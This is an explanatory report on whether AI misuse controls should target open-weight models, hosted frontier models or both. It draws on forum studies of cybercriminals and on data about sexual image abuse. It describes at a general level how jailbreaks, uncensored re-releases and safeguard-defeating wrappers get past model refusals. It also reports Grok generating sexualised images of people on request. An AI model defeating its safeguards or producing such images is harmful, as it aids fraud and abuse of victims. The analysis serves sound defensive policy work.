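# Should Controls on AI Misuse Target Open-Weight Models, Hosted Frontier Models, or Both?

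## Hosted and open-weight models, and the controls each allows

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help people commit crimes, from sending fraudulent emails to breaking into company networks. Governments also worry about their use by terrorists and hostile states. A misuse control is any rule or measure meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, and how much it can do depends on how developers release the model. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and offer access only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. These are hosted models. Other developers release open-weight models, which are published as files that anyone can download and run. Researchers and governments have disagreed for several years over whether controls should concentrate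 on open-weight models, the most capable hosted models, or both.

Hosted and open-weight models differ in whether the developer publishes the model's weights. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, described weights as numerical values that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running a model is a long calculation with these numbers, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. They can also change the model's behaviour by changing the numbers.

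An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for download. "Open source" implies more openness than "open-weight", since most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private. A hosted model, which many writers call a closed or API model, is one whose weights stay private. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. The leading frontier models have mostly been hosted. However, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills.

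### One request to a hosted model

A fraudster might want a phishing email that passes for a notice from a company's payroll office and sends staff to a fake login page. With a hosted model, most of the request's path runs through systems the provider controls, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes many of the places where a provider can step in.

The fraudster first needs an account. Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, and a provider can also ask who the customer is, as OpenAI does for security work. Professionals who pass the vetting for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or look for software flaws, but OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems.

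Users often have their account with another company, whose app passes their requests to the provider. That company is also a control point, where rules can take effect. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that such companies require sign-up and warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. It also suggests attaching a scrambled user ID to each request so that Anthropic can pinpoint violations, though passing on the IDs is voluntary.

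When a user sends a prompt, classifiers, which are models set up to detect particular kinds of violation, scan it in real time. If one flags an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The developer has also trained the model to refuse such requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights. Classifiers may also check the reply before or after it is delivered, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).

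Exchanges with a hosted model also leave a record. Anthropic condenses interactions into summaries and looks for patterns across them, which can expose a campaign even when each message looks harmless on its own. Its staff can then warn the user or close the account. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This count is a poor measure of crime because one person can open many accounts, and Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for use outside its supported regions.

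The last resort is to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models in June 2026 after the US government barred non-US users from them, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026).

None of these barriers is reliable alone. Users share jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. NTIA noted that customers can also weaken a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, where the provider allows it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Providers therefore combine several defences. For its Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes more reliable refusals of harmful cyber requests,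 monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and narrower access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### The same request to a downloaded model

A fraudster who prefers an open-weight model starts at a download site such as Hugging Face, which may require users to accept terms before downloading. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Such a page cannot enforce the policy, and many models don't require even this agreement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models carried permissive licences, whose terms conflict with limits on use.

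Once the fraudster has downloaded the model, the request need never pass through the developer's systems. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) distinguished the places where the model can run. On the fraudster's own computer, there is no filter, log or account unless the fraudster installs one. On rented cloud servers, the developer still sees nothing by default, and the cloud company may be able to apply controls, mainly because it knows who its customer is. An inference provider, which runs models on its own servers for customers, is better placed to apply controls because it knows which models its customers use, and developers may be able to arrange monitoring with it.

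Much open-model use passes through such companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, where open models accounted for about a third of all text processed in late 2025. The figure excludes models that people run privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This also pushes those models towards data centres, though some misuse, such as writing phishing emails, doesn't require a model that large.

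Refusal training is the only safeguard contained in the weights, so the downloaded model may well refuse to write the email. But the fraudster can ask again. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cyberattack tasks, the testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts. The fraudster can also switch to an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Using one takes almost no skill, and although making one takes some, Tse and colleagues stress that a single capable team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model for everyone else.

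### Which controls remain

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists what developers of open-weight models can still do. The table combines that list with the later analysis by Tse and colleagues and the safeguards for hosted models described above.

| Control | Hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Applies to every request, though jailbreaks sometimes defeat it | Stays in the weights, but anyone who holds them can train it away |
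| Input and output filters | The provider runs them on its own servers | Optional: whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The provider can examine requests and look for patterns across accounts | None on private copies; an inference provider can still monitor its customers |
| Identity checks | Possible at sign-up or before access to riskier functions | Out of the developer's hands; download sites and inference providers can make them |
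| Account bans | Cut the user off, at least until the user opens a new account | No account exists on a private copy; an inference provider can ban a customer |
| Withdrawal of the model | Ends access for all users | Slows new downloads and leaves existing copies working |
| Pre-release testing | Guides the launch, and the provider can correct later what it missed | Can still stop or delay a release beforehand, but cannot lead to a recall afterwards |
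| Limits on downloads | The weights stay private unless someone steals or leaks them | Hold only until someone shares a copy elsewhere |

Most of the controls lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, including identity checks, filters and oversight of use, require the developer to control the interface between the user and the model. Download sites and inference providers can restore some of these controls, but the controls then depend on companies that did not build the model and that a determined user can avoid.

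Testing before release matters more for open-weight models for the same reason. The developer of a hosted model can fix faults after launch, but publishing weights can't be undone, so the decision to publish has to account for both how the model behaves as released and what it could do after others modify it. Researchers are also working on safeguards that remain effective after the weights are published, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

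### Why publication cannot be undone

Weights are ordinary computer files. A copy runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off and has no full list of who holds one. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. Removal does little against a motivated person, who can look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

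Some releases bypass the download sites from the start. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA describes as designed to escape control by any one party. Weights from a restricted release can also spread beyond the people they were offered to. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights soon leaked.

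The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Anyone who finds the flaw useful can keep using the old version.

Developers have a reason to go slowly, because they can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the 2026 framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging a release this way gives developers time to find problems, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

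If someone stole a hosted frontier model's weights, they could remove its safeguards, just as they could with an open-weight model, and the developer could not recall the copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025.

### Commodity crime, advanced attacks and the blocked user

How much a lost safeguard matters depends on what the user is trying to do. Commodity crime is high-volume crime that needs little skill, such as mass phishing or romance fraud, in which a criminal feigns affection online until the victim sends money. An advanced attack, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a long intrusion into a well-run company network, needs rare expertise. AISI's test of this kind of intrusion, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that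 it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Advanced attack techniques can become products over time. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how sophisticated cyber operations were once limited to well-resourced states and large corporations, until a criminal market in ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms made them easier for less skilled groups to carry out.

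Two further terms help in judging a control. Uplift is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools and sources give. A fraudster who writes fluent English and already owns a phishing kit may get very little. A novice would get a great deal from a model that guided them through laboratory work no textbook explains. Displacement occurs when a blocked user switches to another model that is good enough for the purpose. A ban might delay the fraudster by an afternoon, while an intruder who needs a model capable of 32 correct steps may find no substitute. If that contrast holds in practice, controls on hosted frontier models would do more against advanced attacks than against ordinary crime. It could fail if, for instance, ordinary criminals don't bother to switch or open-weight models become good enough for the intruder.

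### Marginal risk

Most arguments about open weights now depend on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk already posed by existing models and technologies. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step way to assess it, based on how computer-security specialists model threats. They used it to grade earlier studies of misuse, including a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell arguing that language models could scale up spear phishing (scam emails tailored to each recipient). Applied to spear phishing, the steps are as follows.

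1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. Hazell was clear on this. The culprits would be low-skilled criminals who plan the campaign themselves and leave the writing to a model.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams, but no broader account of how much harm spear phishing was already doing.
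3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The paper contained little analysis of how well those filters work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A more polished email adds harm only if more copies get through or more recipients fall for them. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how open models would help anyone get around the filters.
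5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discussed AI-based detection, without assessing how robust current protections were or whether more were necessary.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The case for alarm rests on existing defences failing, and it weakens if writing scam emails was already cheap without AI. The paper did not examine either point explicitly.

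Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies, on subjects from disinformation to bioweapons, and judged six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society. The gap in the evidence does not show that the risk was small, either.

When they tried the framework themselves, they rated the marginal risk as low for automated discovery of software flaws and as considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. A marginal-risk finding holds for a particular model at a particular time, and the rating for software flaws is now dated. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the discovery of flaws with open models. By April 2026, AISI was recording some of the largest jumps in AI cyberattack capability since it began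 testing, in two hosted models.

The framework, as its authors acknowledge, offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. NTIA, which built its 2024 report on the same concept, pointed out that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might arrive only after the weights are public.

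### How small increments add up

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its own open-weight model with open and closed models then available. It gave that comparison extra weight because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

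Comparison with the latest models has a weakness that Bengio and colleagues emphasised in 2026: small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each looks acceptable by itself. Suppose each of ten releases raises the expected damage from some crime by 5 percent over the release before it. After the tenth, the expected damage is 1.05 to the tenth power, or about 1.63 times its starting level.

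The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already given this warning, using the image of a frog in slowly heating water. It proposed that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then measure each increase against that fixed limit. Competition works against such a limit. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards once a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Each such step can look harmless to the company taking it.

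### Three positions on where controls belong

People who want controls to focus on open-weight models argue that publishing a model's weights removes most safeguards and can never be reversed, so the most important controls have to come before release.

People who want to focus controls on hosted frontier models argue that advanced attacks depend on the most capable systems, which mostly run on providers' servers, where controls can work. They also argue that ordinary criminals will always find a good enough model.

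The case for covering both is that a user blocked by one kind of model can turn to the other. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the risks of open and closed models "should both be managed", possibly with different measures. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

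## What ordinary cybercriminals use: the Cambridge forum study

Cybercriminals discuss their tools, methods and disappointments on online forums, so researchers can use these posts to test the claim that criminals will always find a good enough model. In March 2026, three researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde published a study of how forum members had adopted generative AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Members mostly preferred mainstream hosted products to tools built for crime. The safeguards on those products increasingly frustrated them, and the open-weight models they turned to instead worked less well. AI helped mainly with spam, bots and simple fraud.

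### How the researchers chose and read the posts

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from underground and dark-web forums. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that it holds more than 100 million posts. The forums cover subjects such as stolen accounts, video-game cheating, romance scams and schemes for earning advertising money.

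A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" produced 808,526 threads. The researchers dropped those started before November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Such broad search words catch many threads unrelated to AI, so the total is a poor measure of how much criminals discuss it.

Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of these as being about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are too low, because the software left some threads without a topic, including 43.7 percent of those on six boards devoted to AI.

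Most of the findings come from reading forum threads. The researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics. A small open-weight model, running on their own computers, picked out 2,603 more that seemed to concern AI-assisted coding. Two of the researchers analysed this sample, and one of them read over 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the model's selection overstated how much of the discussion was about AI coding, when other uses were far more common.

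The researchers later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 from the extended collection.

The researchers compared the forum posts with two scenarios that mark the upper and lower limits of what AI might do to cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name borrowed from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents let one person do the work of a criminal gang by automating services that criminals now buy from one another. The milder scenario, "Vibercrime", is named after vibe coding, which means writing software by telling an AI model what to do. In this scenario, coding assistants bring in more beginners and save skilled people some time, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The researchers found traces of both scenarios and concluded that even Vibercrime might overstate the change so far.

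### WormGPT and the decline of "dark AI"

From 2023, sellers on the forums advertised chatbots supposedly made for crime, under names such as WormGPT. The researchers call these products "dark AI". Forum members were fascinated by them, but mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Those who had tried one often reported that it couldn't produce usable code without an expert's guidance. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using dark AI successfully to learn or to build working tools. Discussion declined from early 2024, and even at its peak WormGPT featured in fewer than 25 threads at a time.

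When one much-publicised service closed, people who said they were its developers described it as just an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT or downloading GPT-J 6B, the open model the service used.

WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, and other sellers then took over the name, according to the security company Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Their versions are often simple software that passes requests to models such as Grok or Mixtral, with added instructions meant to defeat the safeguards. Rapid7 does not explain how it sampled the market, so its account is better evidence of how these products work than of how many people buy them. The underlying model matters for controls because Grok's provider can cut off a seller who sends it requests, but nobody can cut off a seller running a private copy of Mixtral,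 which is an open-weight model.

Users of fraud forums show the same modest interest in purpose-built tools. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, covering February 2018 to January 2026. Only 0.30 percent of these mentioned any of the AI terms they searched for. WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names came up 109 times, compared with 375 for ChatGPT.

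Most of the AI talk on Dread came from people discussing techniques. A single hacking community produced 62 percent of it, while the communities devoted to bank fraud and money laundering produced eight mentions between them. Word counts cannot show who used a tool, and Sundriyal and colleagues leave open whether AI had yet to reach the fraud and laundering groups or their members were not discussing it in public.

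### Jailbreaks that stopped working

As interest in dark AI faded, forum members turned to getting past the safeguards of mainstream products. Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex as examples of the products they preferred. Jailbreaks came easily at first, but from late 2024 members complained that new ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than the American ones.

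Others went back to older open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak that works once keeps working. But members found these models slower and less useful, and running them took considerable computing power.

The Cambridge researchers regard this as compelling evidence that safeguards on hosted models hold back beginners. Even when a determined person can get around a safeguard, doing so takes time and money, and many of these schemes earn very little per victim or web page. However, the researchers observed frustration and did not measure whether the safeguards reduced the number of crimes.

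Much of what forum members asked AI to do required no jailbreak. Skilled programmers asked chatbots about error messages they would once have looked up on a search engine, or had them write routine code. Many of the success stories came from members' legitimate jobs and hobbies. Beginners got less out of the tools because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong, and because ready-made criminal scripts were already cheap or free. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better.

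In early 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, much as the software industry did. They used it mainly for ordinary programming in support of illegal businesses, and it still worked best for people who already knew how to code. Members often posted to announce a finished AI-assisted project and complain that it made no money. They also kept attempting jailbreaks, with increasingly elaborate methods.

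### Where AI paid off

Language models helped most clearly in businesses that already depended on volume. Some forum members fill websites with articles, raise the sites' Google rankings and collect the advertising revenue. They used language models to write the articles, or to turn a list of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text. Others sold AI-written e-books. These schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of manual editing.

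AI also helped people who run large numbers of fake social media accounts. Platforms look for repeated wording and regular timing to find these accounts, and generated text makes the accounts look less alike. The University of Edinburgh lists hiding such patterns among the most successful uses of AI, along with bots that make money from fraud or harass women. Running the bots still took skill, since operators had to add automation slowly and vary its timing to avoid a ban.

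In romance fraud, forum members used AI to keep up conversations with more victims, make pictures of invented people and get fake accounts through identity checks. One member described answering victims with voice messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, taking a video call behind a computer-generated face. There was also a market in sexual image abuse.

AI also made some of these businesses harder to run. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam websites, and some members responded by producing more pages. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had grown suspicious of automated messages or were turning to chatbots for company, and a few members concluded that a real person had become more valuable.

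### Eleven thousand uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, August 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and described widespread criminal abuse of them.

Testing every model on the site would have taken too long, so Lin and colleagues used information about how each model was made to identify the uncensored ones. They first collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual content). Model pages often name the earlier model and the training data that the developer used. A model trained on data full of harmful answers, or on data with every refusal removed, is probably uncensored. The researchers mapped these links, trained a classifier on 1,218 models already labelled uncensored and an equal number with safety training, and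 used it to label the rest.

The researchers checked the results by putting 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models responded without a recognisable refusal 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the ordinary models. For malware requests, the rates were 89 and 30 percent. The uncensored models' responses also scored much higher for harmfulness, but other language models gave the scores, and nobody tested whether the malicious code worked.

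The number of distinct models is much smaller than the total of 11,598, because about three quarters are compressed versions of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. Lin and colleagues also count models that never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without any moderation. It is a general-purpose model, so its popularity is very weak evidence of criminal use.

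Lin and colleagues also found 52 applications built on these models on the web. Thirty-seven offered NSFW role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They found 229 more on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most seemed to have harmless purposes. The 14 they classed as malicious offered NSFW role-play or storytelling, and one produced hateful speech in the style of Hitler.

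### From 16,106 forum listings to 20

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the names of uncensored models and found 16,106 listings. They then filtered these for terms related to language models and checked the remaining listings by hand, which left 32 about uncensored models. Of those 32, 20 (62.5 percent) promoted applications built on such models.

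So the 62.5 percent describes what people wrote when they were already discussing uncensored models, not the share of criminals who use them or of forum listings that advertise them. The figure of 20 out of 16,106 also doesn't show that interest was tiny, because the listings were collected by matching keywords, not by sampling forum traffic.

In the other 12 listings, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for services such as WormGPT, and one shared a script for doing so. This fits what the Cambridge researchers saw later, when talk of dark AI had declined and forum members were sharing well-known jailbreaks for open models they could run themselves.

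The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Lin and colleagues measured supply and showed that thousands of uncensored models are available. The Cambridge researchers looked at what forum members said about using AI, and found many more conversations about mainstream products than about dark AI. Criminals may prefer ChatGPT even when uncensored models are plentiful, because it is easier to use and gives better answers. The security company ReliaQuest reports that some criminals are jailbreaking commercial models while others are switching to uncensored open-weight ones.

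The two teams disagree about how dangerous this is. Lin and colleagues call the scale of uncensored models alarming and want hosting sites to actively search for them. The Cambridge researchers mainly advise governments and industry not to panic. The Cambridge team has the better evidence on commodity crime, because it looked for signs that the tools had helped somebody, but the Lin study is the better guide to what a blocked user could turn to.

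### What forum posts can miss

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge sample. Skilled groups that work in private may use AI differently, and some discussion has probably moved to Telegram and Discord. The researchers believe a real breakthrough would still have shown up as tools or services for sale. That is plausible for techniques people can package and sell, but someone with a profitable method of fraud has good reason to keep it secret.

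Discussion of a method can also decline either because it works or because it fails. Talk of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that the method worked and people stopped needing advice. The decline in talk of dark AI, taken alone, could have the same explanation, but the posts contain many complaints and few successes, which suggests that dark AI failed.

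Other forum research mostly supports the picture of curiosity mixed with doubt. Schneier (2026), in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Benoît Dupont, Chad Whelan and Serge-Olivier Paquette, who analysed more than 160 forum conversations. They found growing interest in both legal and criminal AI tools, along with worries that the tools might not work or might expose their users.

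Professional fraud is the largest gap in the study's evidence. The Cambridge researchers saw little direct evidence of AI-generated voices or video in fraud against companies, and suspect that more organised groups carry it out elsewhere. Sundriyal and colleagues, however, cite FBI figures for 2025 of over 22,000 complaints involving AI-enabled fraud, with losses of more than $893 million. These figures depend on victims noticing that AI was involved, and they don't show whether the criminals used hosted or open-weight models.

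The evidence is also becoming dated. The main Cambridge sample ends in December 2025, and the extension to July 2026 could capture only the first reactions to that summer's open-weight models. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that researchers thought the barriers to criminal use of AI had begun to fall. Open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading hosted models, underground markets were selling jailbroken models, and hackers were getting used to working with AI. The examples included a largely automated ransomware attack by one person, though it contained some basic errors.

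But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required technical expertise and computing power. Forum members had complained about older open models for similar reasons. Better open models resolve the complaint about quality, but the most capable ones are also the hardest to run at home.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills. By that estimate, the best open-weight models of July 2026 were roughly as capable as the hosted models of the previous winter, when forum members began adopting Claude in large numbers. The comparison is loose because cyberattack skills differ from everyday coding skills, but it suggests that blocked users in 2027 will find better fallback models than the weak ones of 2024 and 2025.

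### What controls would change for commodity crime

Safeguards on hosted models seem worth keeping even against ordinary crime. Some forum members did switch to older open models, but they ended up with worse tools. If providers dropped their safeguards because substitutes exist, they would give beginners better tools than many could otherwise manage to use.

However, refusals have little effect on the most common uses, because a request for a product description, a polite message in another language or a script that sorts emails looks the same whether or not the customer is a criminal. To detect these uses, a provider has to rely on what it knows about accounts, such as one person running hundreds of them or the same text appearing across a network of bots.

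Criminals already spend money to get around account controls. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, the security company's account of selected forum posts, describes sellers offering shared or brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Rapid7 also describes a trade in stolen AI accounts. In 2026, members of the forums Cambridge studied increasingly discussed racks of mobile phones and rented home internet connections, which make many accounts look like separate customers. Stricter identity checks would raise these costs and make stolen accounts more valuable. Action by a single provider would have less effect because a blocked user can move to another hosted model with weaker safeguards before trying an open one.

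Restricting new open-weight releases would do little about the spam and simple fraud described here, because models that people downloaded years ago can already write the text. Removing uncensored models from Hugging Face would leave many copies elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues found a third of these models on at least one of five other hosting sites. Action against web applications and inference providers looks more promising, because they serve people who can't or won't run a model themselves.

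A limit on new releases could matter more for beginners who want working code or an agent that carries out a whole scheme. The older models work poorly for them, and a capable open model that ran on an ordinary computer would remove much of the difficulty that safeguards on hosted models now create. The forum evidence does not show how much extra crime would follow. Many members who already had capable coding tools in 2026 still struggled to find customers, avoid bans and make a profit.

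## Sexual image abuse: open image generators and the Grok case

Old open-weight models are poor at writing code, but an image generator released in 2022 is good enough for sexual image abuse. Offenders have used open generators to make child sexual abuse images and fake nude pictures of real people. Yet one of the best-documented surges of sexualised images, in January 2026, came from Grok, a hosted chatbot built into the social network X.

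### How open image generators became abuse tools

An image generator learns from captioned pictures how words relate to visual features, and it can combine features that never appeared together in its training data. A model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may therefore be able to produce child sexual abuse images, even if it never trained on any.

Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model ran on a good home graphics card. Its filter for explicit images was a separate piece of code that users could leave out.

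Users also began adapting the model. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra numbers without changing the original weights. This produces a small file that people can share and add to the base model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that the method takes minimal skill and money, and that 15 minutes can be enough to make a LoRA that imitates a particular child. Offenders can also train models on photographs of real abuse, so that survivors' images are used to make new ones.

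Many LoRAs imitate adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitated identifiable people, and 96 percent of the variants imitated women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Downloads are a loose measure of abuse, because some people wanted harmless pictures and others may have made hundreds of sexual images from one file.

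"Nudification" apps removed the remaining technical work for customers, who upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a fake nude. An app's operator can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so customers get the convenience of a hosted product without a large provider's safeguards.

### Why a capability threshold would miss them

Some proposals would apply controls only to models above a threshold of training compute or measured ability. Stable Diffusion's first versions took about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips, according to its documentation. If the chips ran at their full rated speed, that is at most about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or about one-sixtieth of the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training a LoRA for the model adds almost nothing to that compute.

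A capability threshold would do no better. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure rare expertise, such as planning a long network intrusion, and making a fake nude requires no such expertise. A threshold low enough to cover these models would also cover many harmless ones, and it would not remove the copies people already have.

### What the IWF counts

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and the analysts placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe class in UK law.

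Those numbers imply a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. The count of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounted for the whole increase in the total. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 still images, 40 percent more than the 4,512 it gave for all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

Swings of this size partly reflect how the IWF finds and counts the material. The 2025 images came from user reports, according to Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026), and analysts label an image as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes. Such mistakes become rarer as generators improve, and analysts often recognise a synthetic image only because they already know the victim it depicts, so they may be counting some AI images as photographs. A single creator can also raise the count,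 since IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets showing the same child.

Measured by number of reports, however, realistic AI material is a very small but fast-growing share of the child sexual abuse material that the IWF confirms. The IWF received 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images. *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material, so about one in 635 involved realistic AI images.

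Children are also reporting fake images of themselves. Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

None of these counts identifies the model behind each image, so they can't be used to calculate the share made with open-weight models. The evidence that open models play a role is indirect. Training a generator on abuse photographs requires either the weights or a provider that allows it, and no reputable provider would. Some criminal cases also name the model. In 2024, US prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Such cases show that some offenders use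 open models, but they don't show how common this is.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothes. Grok posted the result as a public reply, where the person in the photograph and their followers could see it. The user didn't need their own model or graphics card, or a separate place to share the image.

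The most quoted estimate is that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the estimate, and End Violence Against Women repeats it in *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law*. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time, classified about 65 percent of the sample as sexualised, and scaled up. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children.

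With a sample that large, chance would move the 65 percent by less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The group counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not examine the users' requests, so it could not tell how many pictures showed someone who had not consented. The New York Times used a narrower measure and a nine-day period, and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Neither total is comparable to the IWF's 8,029, because the IWF counts only images it judges criminal under UK law. By either estimate, a single product produced sexualised images on a very large scale within days.

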